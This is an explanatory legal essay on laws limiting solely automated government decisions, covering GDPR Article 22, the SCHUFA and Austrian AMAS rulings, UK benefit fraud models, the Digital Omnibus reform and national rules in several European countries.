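# Legal rights against solely automated state decisions, and what their enforcement has shown

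## Solely automated decisions by the state and the laws that limit them

A solely automated decision is a decision about a person reached without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome actually considers the case, so a clerk clicking "confirm" on a list of results does not count. Governments make solely automated decisions when a computer grants a permit, sets a tax bill or stops a benefit and no official considers the case before the result takes effect. Several laws, most of them European, give people a right not to be subject to such decisions, or at least a right to give their side. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data.

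An Australian tax dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether an official has decided anything. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, about A$335,000 of it interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request entered some details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, which the officer had not read, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank and paid on the due date. According to *'It is a bad look'*, an account of the case, the office wrote again in May 2016 to tell him that the earlier letter was an error and that he had 14 days to pay about A$361,000 in interest.

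Pintarich lost in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges read the letter as he had, but two held that it was not a decision to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions and people became involved only on review. He also warned against letting an agency disown a letter that clearly looked like its decision. The legal scholar Anna Huggins wrote in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) that the case put in doubt whether the traditional doctrines governing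 official power still suit the digital age.

A person did handle Pintarich's request, so the case is not a pure example of automation. But the absence of human thought worked in the state's favour, because without it there was no decision and so no waiver. Under European data protection law, the individual may complain about the same absence. In *Minding the machine*, the Norwegian-based lawyer Lee Bygrave (2000) had already considered whether software can make a "decision" for the purposes of EU law. He conceded that the word ordinarily suggests a mental act, but thought the better answer was yes, either because the program's logical steps are close enough to those of a mind or because whoever is responsible for programming it remains the decision-maker.

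### The steps of a government decision

An agency handling a welfare payment, for example, starts with data from the claimant and from other agencies' records. It applies a rule, which might calculate the weekly rate, or a score, which might estimate how likely the claim is to contain a mistake. Before making any formal decision, the agency may use the result to choose whose case officials will investigate, a practice known as risk selection. It then decides whether to pay, reduce or cancel the benefit, or claim money back. Finally, it sends a notice, recovers any debt and handles any appeal.

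A machine can replace a person at almost any step in this sequence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers systems that make a decision outright, recommend one, show officials the relevant law and policy when they need it, or do part of the fact-finding by matching data. The consequences depend on the step. A mistaken match at the start affects everything that follows. In Pintarich's case, the problem arose at the notice, because the template contained words nobody intended. With risk selection, the computer determines who has to answer questions, even if an official makes every formal decision.

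Governments most often keep a person involved at the appeal stage, though that person's legal position can be unclear. Some Australian statutes let an official replace a machine's decision with a new one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) asks departments that commission legislation to work out whether the new decision can itself be reviewed on its merits, and how the power to replace a decision fits with any existing duty to review a colleague's decision personally.

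### Deciding and advising

When a system only recommends, an official still has to make the decision, at least formally. Bygrave argued that under the EU's 1995 rules, such a decision still rests "solely" on automated processing if nobody exercises any real influence over the outcome. It would be just as odd to count writing the program as human involvement, because people write all programs and no decision would then be solely automated.

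A recent Australian failure falls in this gap. The Targeted Compliance Framework makes unemployed people complete set activities in return for income support. Since April 2022 the law has required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that nobody had changed the computer system to match. According to Information Age's *Not lawful: govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*, the system went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and officers did not consider the job seeker's circumstances. iTnews, in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, described the system as "predominantly automated". That is fair, since an officer made an entry in each case, but no officer decided whether the payment should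 stop. Shepparton News gives the Ombudsman's count as 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, somewhat below the 1,009 in Information Age's headline, and reports that the government has kept the system paused since 2025.

The officers did not use their administrative discretion, which is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes or weigh circumstances. Legislators usually create it with the word "may", or with a standard that calls for judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". According to the Ombudsman's guide, its purpose is to let agencies tailor outcomes to individual circumstances. Discretion is therefore the part of a statute that is hardest to turn into code. A government can avoid this difficulty by rewriting the statute so that it requires no judgement. The idea is decades old, and Bygrave traces a German term for drafting law to suit automation,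 *automationsgerechte Rechtsetzung*, to a 1974 article.

### Written rules and learned models

Automated decisions do not require artificial intelligence. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's income, needed only arithmetic. A hand-written rule is an instruction composed by a person, such as a formula that converts income into a rate of payment. In a learned model, software works out from past cases how much each fact should count. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's information regulator, urges agencies to disclose everything from simple calculators to machine learning, "not just AI".

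The difference between written rules and learned models matters mainly for finding and explaining mistakes. A lawyer who checks a written rule against the statute can see where they differ, but a learned model may have no single line that is wrong. Witnesses quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, said that models tend to perpetuate biases in their training data and that many are too opaque for the people affected to contest. One witness, Jie Lu, said that conventional machine learning returns consistent outputs for consistent inputs, whereas generative AI can produce different content from the same input. This difference bears on equal treatment. The inquiry cited a 2024 report that found automated decision-making in every portfolio of the New South Wales government but only limited use of generative AI.

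### How the right developed

France enacted the right in January 1978. Section 2 of its data protection law, in Bygrave's translation, barred judges appraising someone's conduct from relying on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could rely on such processing if it was not the sole basis of their decision. Section 3 entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind results asserted against them. Portugal adopted a similar provision in 1991 and Spain in 1992, but very few countries had one before the European Community legislated.

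The European Commission gave the Community's reasons in the drafts. In 1990 it wrote that powerful institutions might judge a person on his "data shadow" alone and so deprive him of any influence over the decision. By 1992 it also worried that an official "may attach too much weight" to a computer's output because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

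Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive then required every member state to grant a right against certain solely automated decisions. The decision had to have legal effects or affect the person significantly, and the processing had to evaluate "personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or conduct. The second condition made it unclear whether the article covered simple calculations. It did not cover a cash machine refusing money because the account is empty. Bygrave found no obvious answer for a pension decision based only on income and assets, though he saw solid grounds for including it. Member states could also permit automated decisions by statute if the statute contained safeguards. They did not have to forbid such decisions. Belgium did, while Norway, which is outside the Union, left it to each person to invoke the right.

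Bygrave compared the article to a house of cards because the right failed if any one of its conditions was not met. He also expected it to matter more against companies than against governments, at least in countries where people already had broad rights of appeal against public bodies. That expectation depends on people noticing errors and appealing.

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced the Directive. Its Article 22 gives people a right against decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) calls Article 22 the most notable law of its type. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions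 Based on Profiling*, thought the new article looked stronger than the old one, though they had doubts. There was a long dispute over whether people must invoke the right before it protects them. The Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, ended it in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by treating Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*.

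The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, includes a parallel right in its revised data protection treaty, *Convention 108+* (2018). The treaty protects people from significant, purely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The official commentary gives refusal of a social benefit as an example, and would let the person show that the data are inaccurate or that the profile does not fit. This is more a right to a hearing than a right to a human decision, and here too a state can authorise the decision by law if it adds safeguards. The revised treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and Moldova's in May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

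### The reasons for the right, and the case for automation

The argument from dignity applies even when the machine's decision is correct. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) traces Article 22 to the aim of protecting people from being treated as mere objects, but questions whether an article with so many exceptions achieves it. Bygrave suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, itself be a significant effect.

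The remaining reasons are more practical. A program considers only the facts its designers provided for, so it treats an unusual case like any other. People also need to know why they lost and to have someone who can hear their reply, which was the purpose of France's section 3. A program's errors can also affect more people than those of a careless official, who harms only the people whose files they handle. One outdated instruction in the job seekers' system went on cancelling payments for more than two years.

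But people are slow and inconsistent. Two officials can read the same file and reach different results for reasons neither could defend. A fixed rule treats like cases alike and frees staff for the difficult ones. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, accept that automated systems can in principle be "more accurate, fast and fair than human beings", because they can analyse far more data. Anton van den Hengel told the Australian inquiry that a machine's bias is also easier to measure and correct than a person's. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society, another witness, replied that attempts to control bias in outputs had not yet proved effective.

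Van den Hengel is probably right about systems that somebody audits. But the benefit cancellations show that an agency can run an unlawful rule for years without checking it, even when the rule is easy to read. The case for automation seems strongest where a statute fixes the answer once the facts are known, since an official who repeats the calculation adds delay and may make a mistake. It is much weaker where the law allows officials discretion, because giving everyone the same answer can itself be unlawful.

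### Bans by function and rules based on capability

Article 22's limit depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Legislators can instead base a limit on a system's purpose or power.

A function-based ban forbids using any system, simple or advanced, for a named purpose. France's 1978 rule for judges was close to such a ban, and the EU's AI Act contains a list of them.

A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, or a proxy for it such as the computing power used in training, so the duties can begin before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

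## When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that three conditions must all be met for Article 22(1) to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or similarly significant.

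A decision that meets all three conditions can still be lawful. Article 22(2) allows the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Governments mostly rely on legal authorisation.

### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the articles, a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The Court of Justice has treated any act with legal or similarly significant effects on a person as capable of being a decision, whereas the Australian judges in *Pintarich* looked for a mental process. On the Court's approach, the word "decision" adds very little to the condition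 about effects.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply once there is meaningful human involvement, however much software the agency uses. Whether it covers simple calculations is less clear. The 1995 Directive's condition about "personal aspects" had left this in doubt, and recital 71 of the GDPR still describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects". The Court repeated that description in SCHUFA, but it did not have to decide whether a simple calculation is enough, because credit scoring is obviously profiling. A program that compares income with a threshold is probably covered, since Article 22 refers to automated processing "including profiling", and "including" would be an odd word if the article covered only profiling.

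Cancelling a benefit has legal effects because it changes what the state owes someone. Refusing a loan usually doesn't change anyone's legal rights, but recital 71 lists it as an example of a decision the article covers, so the article must also cover decisions that cause serious practical harm. Neither the article nor the recital sets a threshold for how serious the harm must be.

### A right to invoke or a prohibition

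Before 2023, lawyers disagreed about what an agency had to do when a decision met all three conditions. The two readings appear in the title of a 2022 article that Mike cites, "Prohibition or Data Subject Right?" If Article 22 only gives people a right to object, an agency may automate these decisions until someone complains, whereas a prohibition bars it from starting unless one of the exceptions applies.

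The text gave reasonable support to the weaker reading, that Article 22 only gives people a right to object. The article uses the word "right", whereas the GDPR uses "prohibited" when it forbids something outright, as it does with most uses of sensitive data under Article 9. But a right to object is of little use to someone who gets a letter about a benefit and cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

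The Court of Justice chose the stronger reading, holding in a few lines that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" that people do not have to invoke individually. It relied on the article's structure, which lists the only cases where solely automated decisions are allowed, and on its purpose of protecting people from the risks of automated processing. The Court did not discuss the contrast with Article 9. Under this ruling, an agency has to identify which exception it relies on before it switches the system on, and a data protection authority can act even if nobody has objected.

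### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

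OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she challenged it before the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, even though a bank decided on the loan.

The Court answered that it was, if the third party receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Whether a third party does so is a question of fact. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low, and a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out how much the Court relied on that description. The Court reasoned that the score itself significantly affected the applicant because it played "a determining role".

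The Court applied "solely" to the score, not to the bank's loan decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the Court considered what the bank did with it only when assessing the score's effects. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee opens the file and then follows the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment the same way, noting that humans may have been involved but followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

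The Court refused to treat the score as a merely preparatory act, mainly because doing so would have left a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand information about its logic only from the bank, which generally does not have it, and not from SCHUFA, which does.

This solution makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. The same score could be a decision when a bank follows it mechanically, but only information when a landlord weighs it against references and payslips. The Court also gave no figure for "draws strongly". Following the score in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the judgment does not show whether 70% would be.

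Public bodies that buy or share scores have the same problem. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply falls on the credit reference agency and not just on the lender. Suppose a tax office estimates the risk that a household has undeclared income and sends the result to a housing office, which turns down nearly everyone with a high figure. On the Court's reasoning, the tax office has made a decision under Article 22, although it never saw the housing application, and it needs its own exception. A company that sells such scores to a municipality needs one too. A contract stating that the recipient decides will not help, because the Court rejected essentially the same defence from SCHUFA. The producer of a score has to find out how recipients use it. A recipient that wants to show it does not draw strongly on the score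 needs records of cases in which its officials departed from the score.

The authorising law may also be worded too narrowly. German law had a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was sufficient, because the provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

It is unclear whether the judgment applies when an agency calculates a score for its own staff to use. The Court stressed that three parties were involved. The gap it described does not arise in the same way inside one organisation, because the person can ask that organisation about both the score and the decision. The Austrian courts had to consider such a system.

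### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began work in 2016 on a system to sort unemployed people by their job prospects, and started a pilot at the end of 2018. According to PPC Land, a trade news site that has reported on the litigation, the system (AMAS) calculated each person's chance of finding work from their age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, career history and length of unemployment, and from the state of the regional labour market. Some of these categories were crude. For example, education had three levels, the highest of which was a high-school diploma.

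The result put each person in one of three groups. For those with high chances, the service concentrated on placing them quickly. The middle group could get every kind of intensive support. People with low chances kept access to 90–95% of the support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when the service had planned to make it mandatory. The authority argued that the classification created new information about people, which required explicit legal authorisation. It also feared automation bias and cited expert reports on it. The service appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour in December 2020. On 21 December 2023 the higher Administrative Court overturned that ruling on the basis of SCHUFA, which the Court of Justice had decided two weeks earlier. This suggests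 that the reasoning in SCHUFA is not limited to scores that one organisation passes to another.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided for the service a second time. It found that the advisers' part in the decision was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". An adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their chances. Advisers could see an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were authorised or even obliged to depart from the classification in individual cases, and once they had corrected a value, the software could not change it back. Advisers learned in training to look for things the system did not record, such as debt, housing problems, motivation and more detailed qualifications. The service also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in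 if someone routinely accepted the computer's result. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

### Can both rulings be right?

The SCHUFA and AMAS rulings are compatible as statements of law. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score counts as a decision only if its recipient draws strongly on it, and the Austrian court found that the advisers using AMAS did not draw strongly on its classifications. An adviser could also learn why AMAS had classified someone as it did, while a bank generally cannot get an equivalent explanation from the company SCHUFA.

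The evidence is harder to reconcile. The Wiesbaden court described what banks did when a score was low, while the reasons PPC Land reports from the Austrian judgment mostly concern the instructions, training and controls that the service had introduced. The Austrian court saw no indication that advisers would let AMAS decide despite these measures. But the pilot had begun two years before the ban, and a service that monitors its advisers' corrections ought to have figures on them. If the advisers left 98 out of 100 classifications unchanged, AMAS would look a lot like SCHUFA, regardless of the training.

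A high rate of agreement would not show that advisers defer to the score either, because a conscientious adviser will agree with a fairly accurate score most of the time. It would be more informative to check whether the classification changed when the interview brought up something the system could not know, such as a university degree.

The Court of Justice restated in SCHUFA that whoever is responsible for processing personal data must be able to show that the processing complies with the GDPR's principles. If the same applies to human involvement, the employment service should have to show that its advisers exercise their own judgement, and a lack of evidence that they defer to the score should not be enough. The Austrian court seems to have accepted weaker evidence than SCHUFA calls for. Its list of safeguards is still useful, mainly as a description of what an agency should have in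 place before anyone measures whether the safeguards work.

### Being picked for investigation

Unlike AMAS, which sorted people to help them, risk selection sorts them for checking. An official normally makes the decision that follows, so agencies tend to regard the selection as outside Article 22.

It is reasonable to argue that selecting a person's file for a check is not a decision under Article 22, because the selection does not change what that person is entitled to. Offices have always chosen files to check, by hunch or at random, and few people would call that a decision about the person concerned. If every selection counted as a decision, an agency might need statutory authority just to set the order of its work.

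But the Court refused in SCHUFA to treat the label "preparatory" as decisive. Recital 71 also suggests that monitoring can fall under the article, since it lists "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring" among the automated decision-making that a law may authorise. Mike argues that simply not being selected for something does not affect a person significantly enough, but that a flag does if it changes their standing within a system and so their later access to opportunities.

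Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on which step is examined. A model that flags claims may determine, without human involvement, who gets investigated, but it does not determine who loses money. If the selection is the relevant act, it easily qualifies as a decision and as solely automated, and only the significance of its effects is left to argue about. If the relevant act is the final decision on the benefit, the answer depends on how officials treat the flagged files, as in SCHUFA and AMAS.

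The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers a well-documented example. The UK has left the EU and has its own version of the rule, so SCHUFA does not bind its courts, but the facts are a good test of the EU rule. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment. According to The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), the algorithm looked for patterns in past claims that contained fraud or error and scored new claims against them. A high score paused the payment while a human reviewer decided whether to release the money or pass the claim on for further investigation. The outcome then went back into the algorithm.

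The pause matters most for Article 22. While it applied, a high score by itself kept money from people who had asked for it because they could not pay their bills. That effect is hard to call insignificant, even if a member of staff later approved the payment. The department has since stopped pausing payments during these checks. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs the department made the change after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. So the same model and scores might fall under Article 22 in one year and outside it in another because the department changed how it handles payments.

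If payments are not paused, being selected for a review mostly means the trouble of the check itself. Turn2us' *Managing your Universal Credit (UC) claim*, a charity's guide last reviewed in February 2026, describes the department's newer "automated claimant reviews". The department contacts the person through their online journal, asks for documents such as bank statements and holds a telephone interview. The guide says that selection does not mean the person has done anything wrong. The check is a nuisance for someone with their papers in order, but it is more serious for a person who is ill or cannot easily get the documents, particularly if failing to reply can put the payment at risk. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K, quoted in Big Issue, says that review teams' suspensions can go on for months and that a suspension is just as devastating when a human orders it.

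DWP counted 8.4 million people on Universal Credit in January 2026. If a model selected 1% of them, 84,000 people would go through such a review.

The department replies that a member of staff always makes the final decision on fraud or error. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, in Civil Service World, reports figures from a letter to MPs that partly support this. Over three years, the Advances model flagged about 7,000 high-risk requests that agents reviewed and rejected, and these rejections directly saved less than £5 million. But the number of rejections shows only that a person took part. To judge whether agents draw strongly on the score, one would also need to know how many flagged requests they approved.

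DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* argues for selecting by risk because doing nothing would expose public money to fraud, and demanding full evidence from everyone before paying an advance would delay every honest claimant. This is a good argument for risk selection, but not for keeping it outside Article 22. Even if a flag counts as a decision, DWP can keep using the model as long as a law authorises the selection and gives people safeguards.

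Under the current wording of Article 22, a brief request for documents probably does not affect someone significantly enough for the article to apply, but a flag that stops or delays a payment probably does. Long and demanding investigations are less clear, and the SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether the article covers them.

### The parallel rule for police data

The GDPR does not apply when the police and other competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Directive 2016/680 applies instead, and its Article 11 is the counterpart of Article 22. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Unlike Article 22, it has no exceptions for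 consent or contract. Because it is explicitly worded as a prohibition, it avoids the dispute that arose over Article 22. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Both laws can apply to a welfare fraud case at different stages. The GDPR applies when a benefits office checks claims. If the office flags a claim as suspicious and a criminal investigation follows, the investigators' use of that flag falls under the Directive, as implemented in national law.

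### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. Council of the EU (2026), a draft from May 2026, shows the Council's edits alongside the Commission's text. The Council of the EU represents the governments of the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe. The Commission's version replaced the article's opening statement of a person's right with a rule that a significant decision may rest solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Commission also widened the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

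EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise said in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to drop the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

Logically, "may, but only where" rules out the same decisions as "may not, unless". But the critics are right that the change in wording could affect interpretation, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the article began with a permission. The new contract exception would matter for banks, insurers and employers. It would matter much less for decisions by the state, because someone claiming a benefit does not usually have a contract with the agency, and the Commission did not change the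 exception for decisions authorised by law.

Governments in the Council resisted the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop that structure. In April the Council's presidency wrote in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that several delegations had asked it to preserve both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the article. The May draft therefore restores "the right not to be subject to" such a decision. Recital 38 still includes the Commission's point about contracts, that the possibility of a human making the decision does not stop an organisation from automating it.

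*Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a pro-reform submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the Council's second draft was practically the same as the present Article 22 and so failed to make fully automated decisions fit for the future. It argued that even the wider contract exception left unclear whether an organisation choosing between equally effective methods would also have to consider a human decision. If so, data protection authorities could keep interpreting the article as before. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the blog Truth on the Market, made a related complaint about the definition of personal data. The Council had moved the substance of a change to that definition from the articles into a recital, and the post warned against letting the body that enforces a law decide its scope. The same worry applies to recital 38, since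 a recital can guide interpretation but cannot override an article.

The Council was due to agree its position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the agreed changes on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with the Council having kept its spring compromise, but it does not prove that the wording of the article and recital 38 stayed the same.

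The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. The Council's May draft postpones changes to the police directive until the amended GDPR has passed, so the two laws' rules on automated decisions could differ for a time.

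## Laws that allow the state to decide without a human

Governments mostly rely on the exception in Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, which allows solely automated decisions that EU or national law authorises. The authorising law must lay down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. In effect, each parliament can decide how far the EU's prohibition on these decisions binds its own state.

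### Why governments need legislation

The exceptions for consent and contract rarely help a public body. Consent must be freely given, which is unlikely under recital 43 of the GDPR where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, "in particular where the controller is a public authority". Someone who needs housing benefit, for example, is hardly free to refuse. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so a tax office could not rely on it. The contract exception is relevant in only a few cases, such as when a city rents out a flat.

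Under Recital 41, the authorising law can be a legal instrument other than an Act of parliament, if it is clear and precise and people can foresee how it will apply.

The GDPR is less clear about the safeguards. Article 22(3) lists three minimum rights: to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. But it applies them only to decisions based on contract or consent, which left open whether national laws authorising automated decisions must provide them too. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied on recital 71 to hold that a national law under Article 22(2)(b) must provide at least these three rights, as well as sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination.

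Under Article 22(4), a law that authorises automated decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, must also serve a substantial public interest, unless the person has explicitly consented. This condition applies to many decisions on disability and sickness benefits.

### Where five countries draw the line

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding ruling in an individual case) without any human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts leave it the final decision on whether the statutory conditions are met, as with an examiner's mark or a civil servant's appraisal. A vague word in a statute does not create a margin by itself. German courts decide for themselves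 whether a trader is "unreliable", for example, so section 35a would in theory allow the legislature to let a computer decide even that question. Section 24 of the same Act offers some protection by requiring an authority that uses automated systems to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the system would have missed.

The German bar on automating discretion does not extend to tax and social security, which have their own procedural codes. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allow a computer to decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A case that calls for discretion will usually provide such a reason, but neither provision mentions discretion. The test is therefore looser in two areas where the state makes a great many decisions about individuals.

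In Finland, whether a decision can be automated depends more on the case than on the statute. Since 2023, section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules drawn up in advance from the applicable law, so it cannot use criteria that a model has learned from data. The person affected must be able to ask for a correction free of charge, unless the decision simply granted their request.

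A Finnish agency can thus automate the easy applications under a provision and send the hard ones to staff. It can also have an official assess the one difficult point in a case and use a computer to complete the decision. This suits how offices work, but the agency judges in advance which facts need weighing, and an agency short of staff has an incentive to decide that few do.

A 2018 French law lets authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, but restricts which algorithms they may use this way. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, arguing that officials would stop judging individual situations and that, with self-learning algorithms, the administration might not even know which rules it had applied. The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC because of its conditions. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and,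 on request, explain the algorithm's main features. An algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if secrecy prevents that explanation or if the algorithm processes sensitive data. Anyone can ask the administration to reconsider a decision, and the administration may not rely on the algorithm alone when it does so.

The Council added that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. It concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision. An authority could still use a machine-learning model that it tested and froze after training, because the model would no longer revise its own rules, but the authority may be unable to explain it in enough detail. The Council also accepted that an algorithm may assess someone's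 situation if the authority has fixed the criteria in advance. France could therefore let a computer award discretionary grants from a table of points, which section 35a would not allow in Germany.

Article 40 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, but only if they are made "other than on the basis of profiling". An agency may therefore automatically fine the owner of a speeding car from a photograph of the number plate, but it may not automatically refuse a benefit because a model predicts fraud. The permission is general, so agencies do not need a separate statute for each system. Article 40 spells out the three rights from Article 22(3) of the GDPR only for organisations that are not public authorities. Public authorities must instead take "suitable measures", and people can use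 the ordinary procedure for objecting to an official decision. Since SCHUFA, that procedure has to give them access to a human with the power to intervene.

Swedish law places hardly any limit on automated state decisions. Under section 28 of the 2017 Administrative Procedure Act, a decision may be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The section does not mention discretion, profiling or the kind of software. The Act's general rules on hearing the parties, giving reasons and appealing protect the people affected. It is debatable whether those rules satisfy Article 22(2)(b), which requires the authorising law to contain the safeguards.

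The German and Finnish tests seem to me to target the cases machines handle badly better than the French and Dutch ones do, since a simple written rule can ignore someone's circumstances as thoroughly as a learned model can. But no test of this kind ensures that the rule in the computer is correct, and a wrong formula that involves no discretion, profiling or learning could pass all five.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

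The UK has moved away from this model. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. On 31 March, the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on guidance about the new articles.

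For most significant decisions, a British authority no longer needs a law that specifically authorises automation. Article 22C instead requires it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article sets no deadline for any of this, though ministers can add requirements by regulation.

Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. They need the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authorisation. Something like the old rule therefore still applies to a benefits system that uses medical records, but not to one that uses only bank balances.

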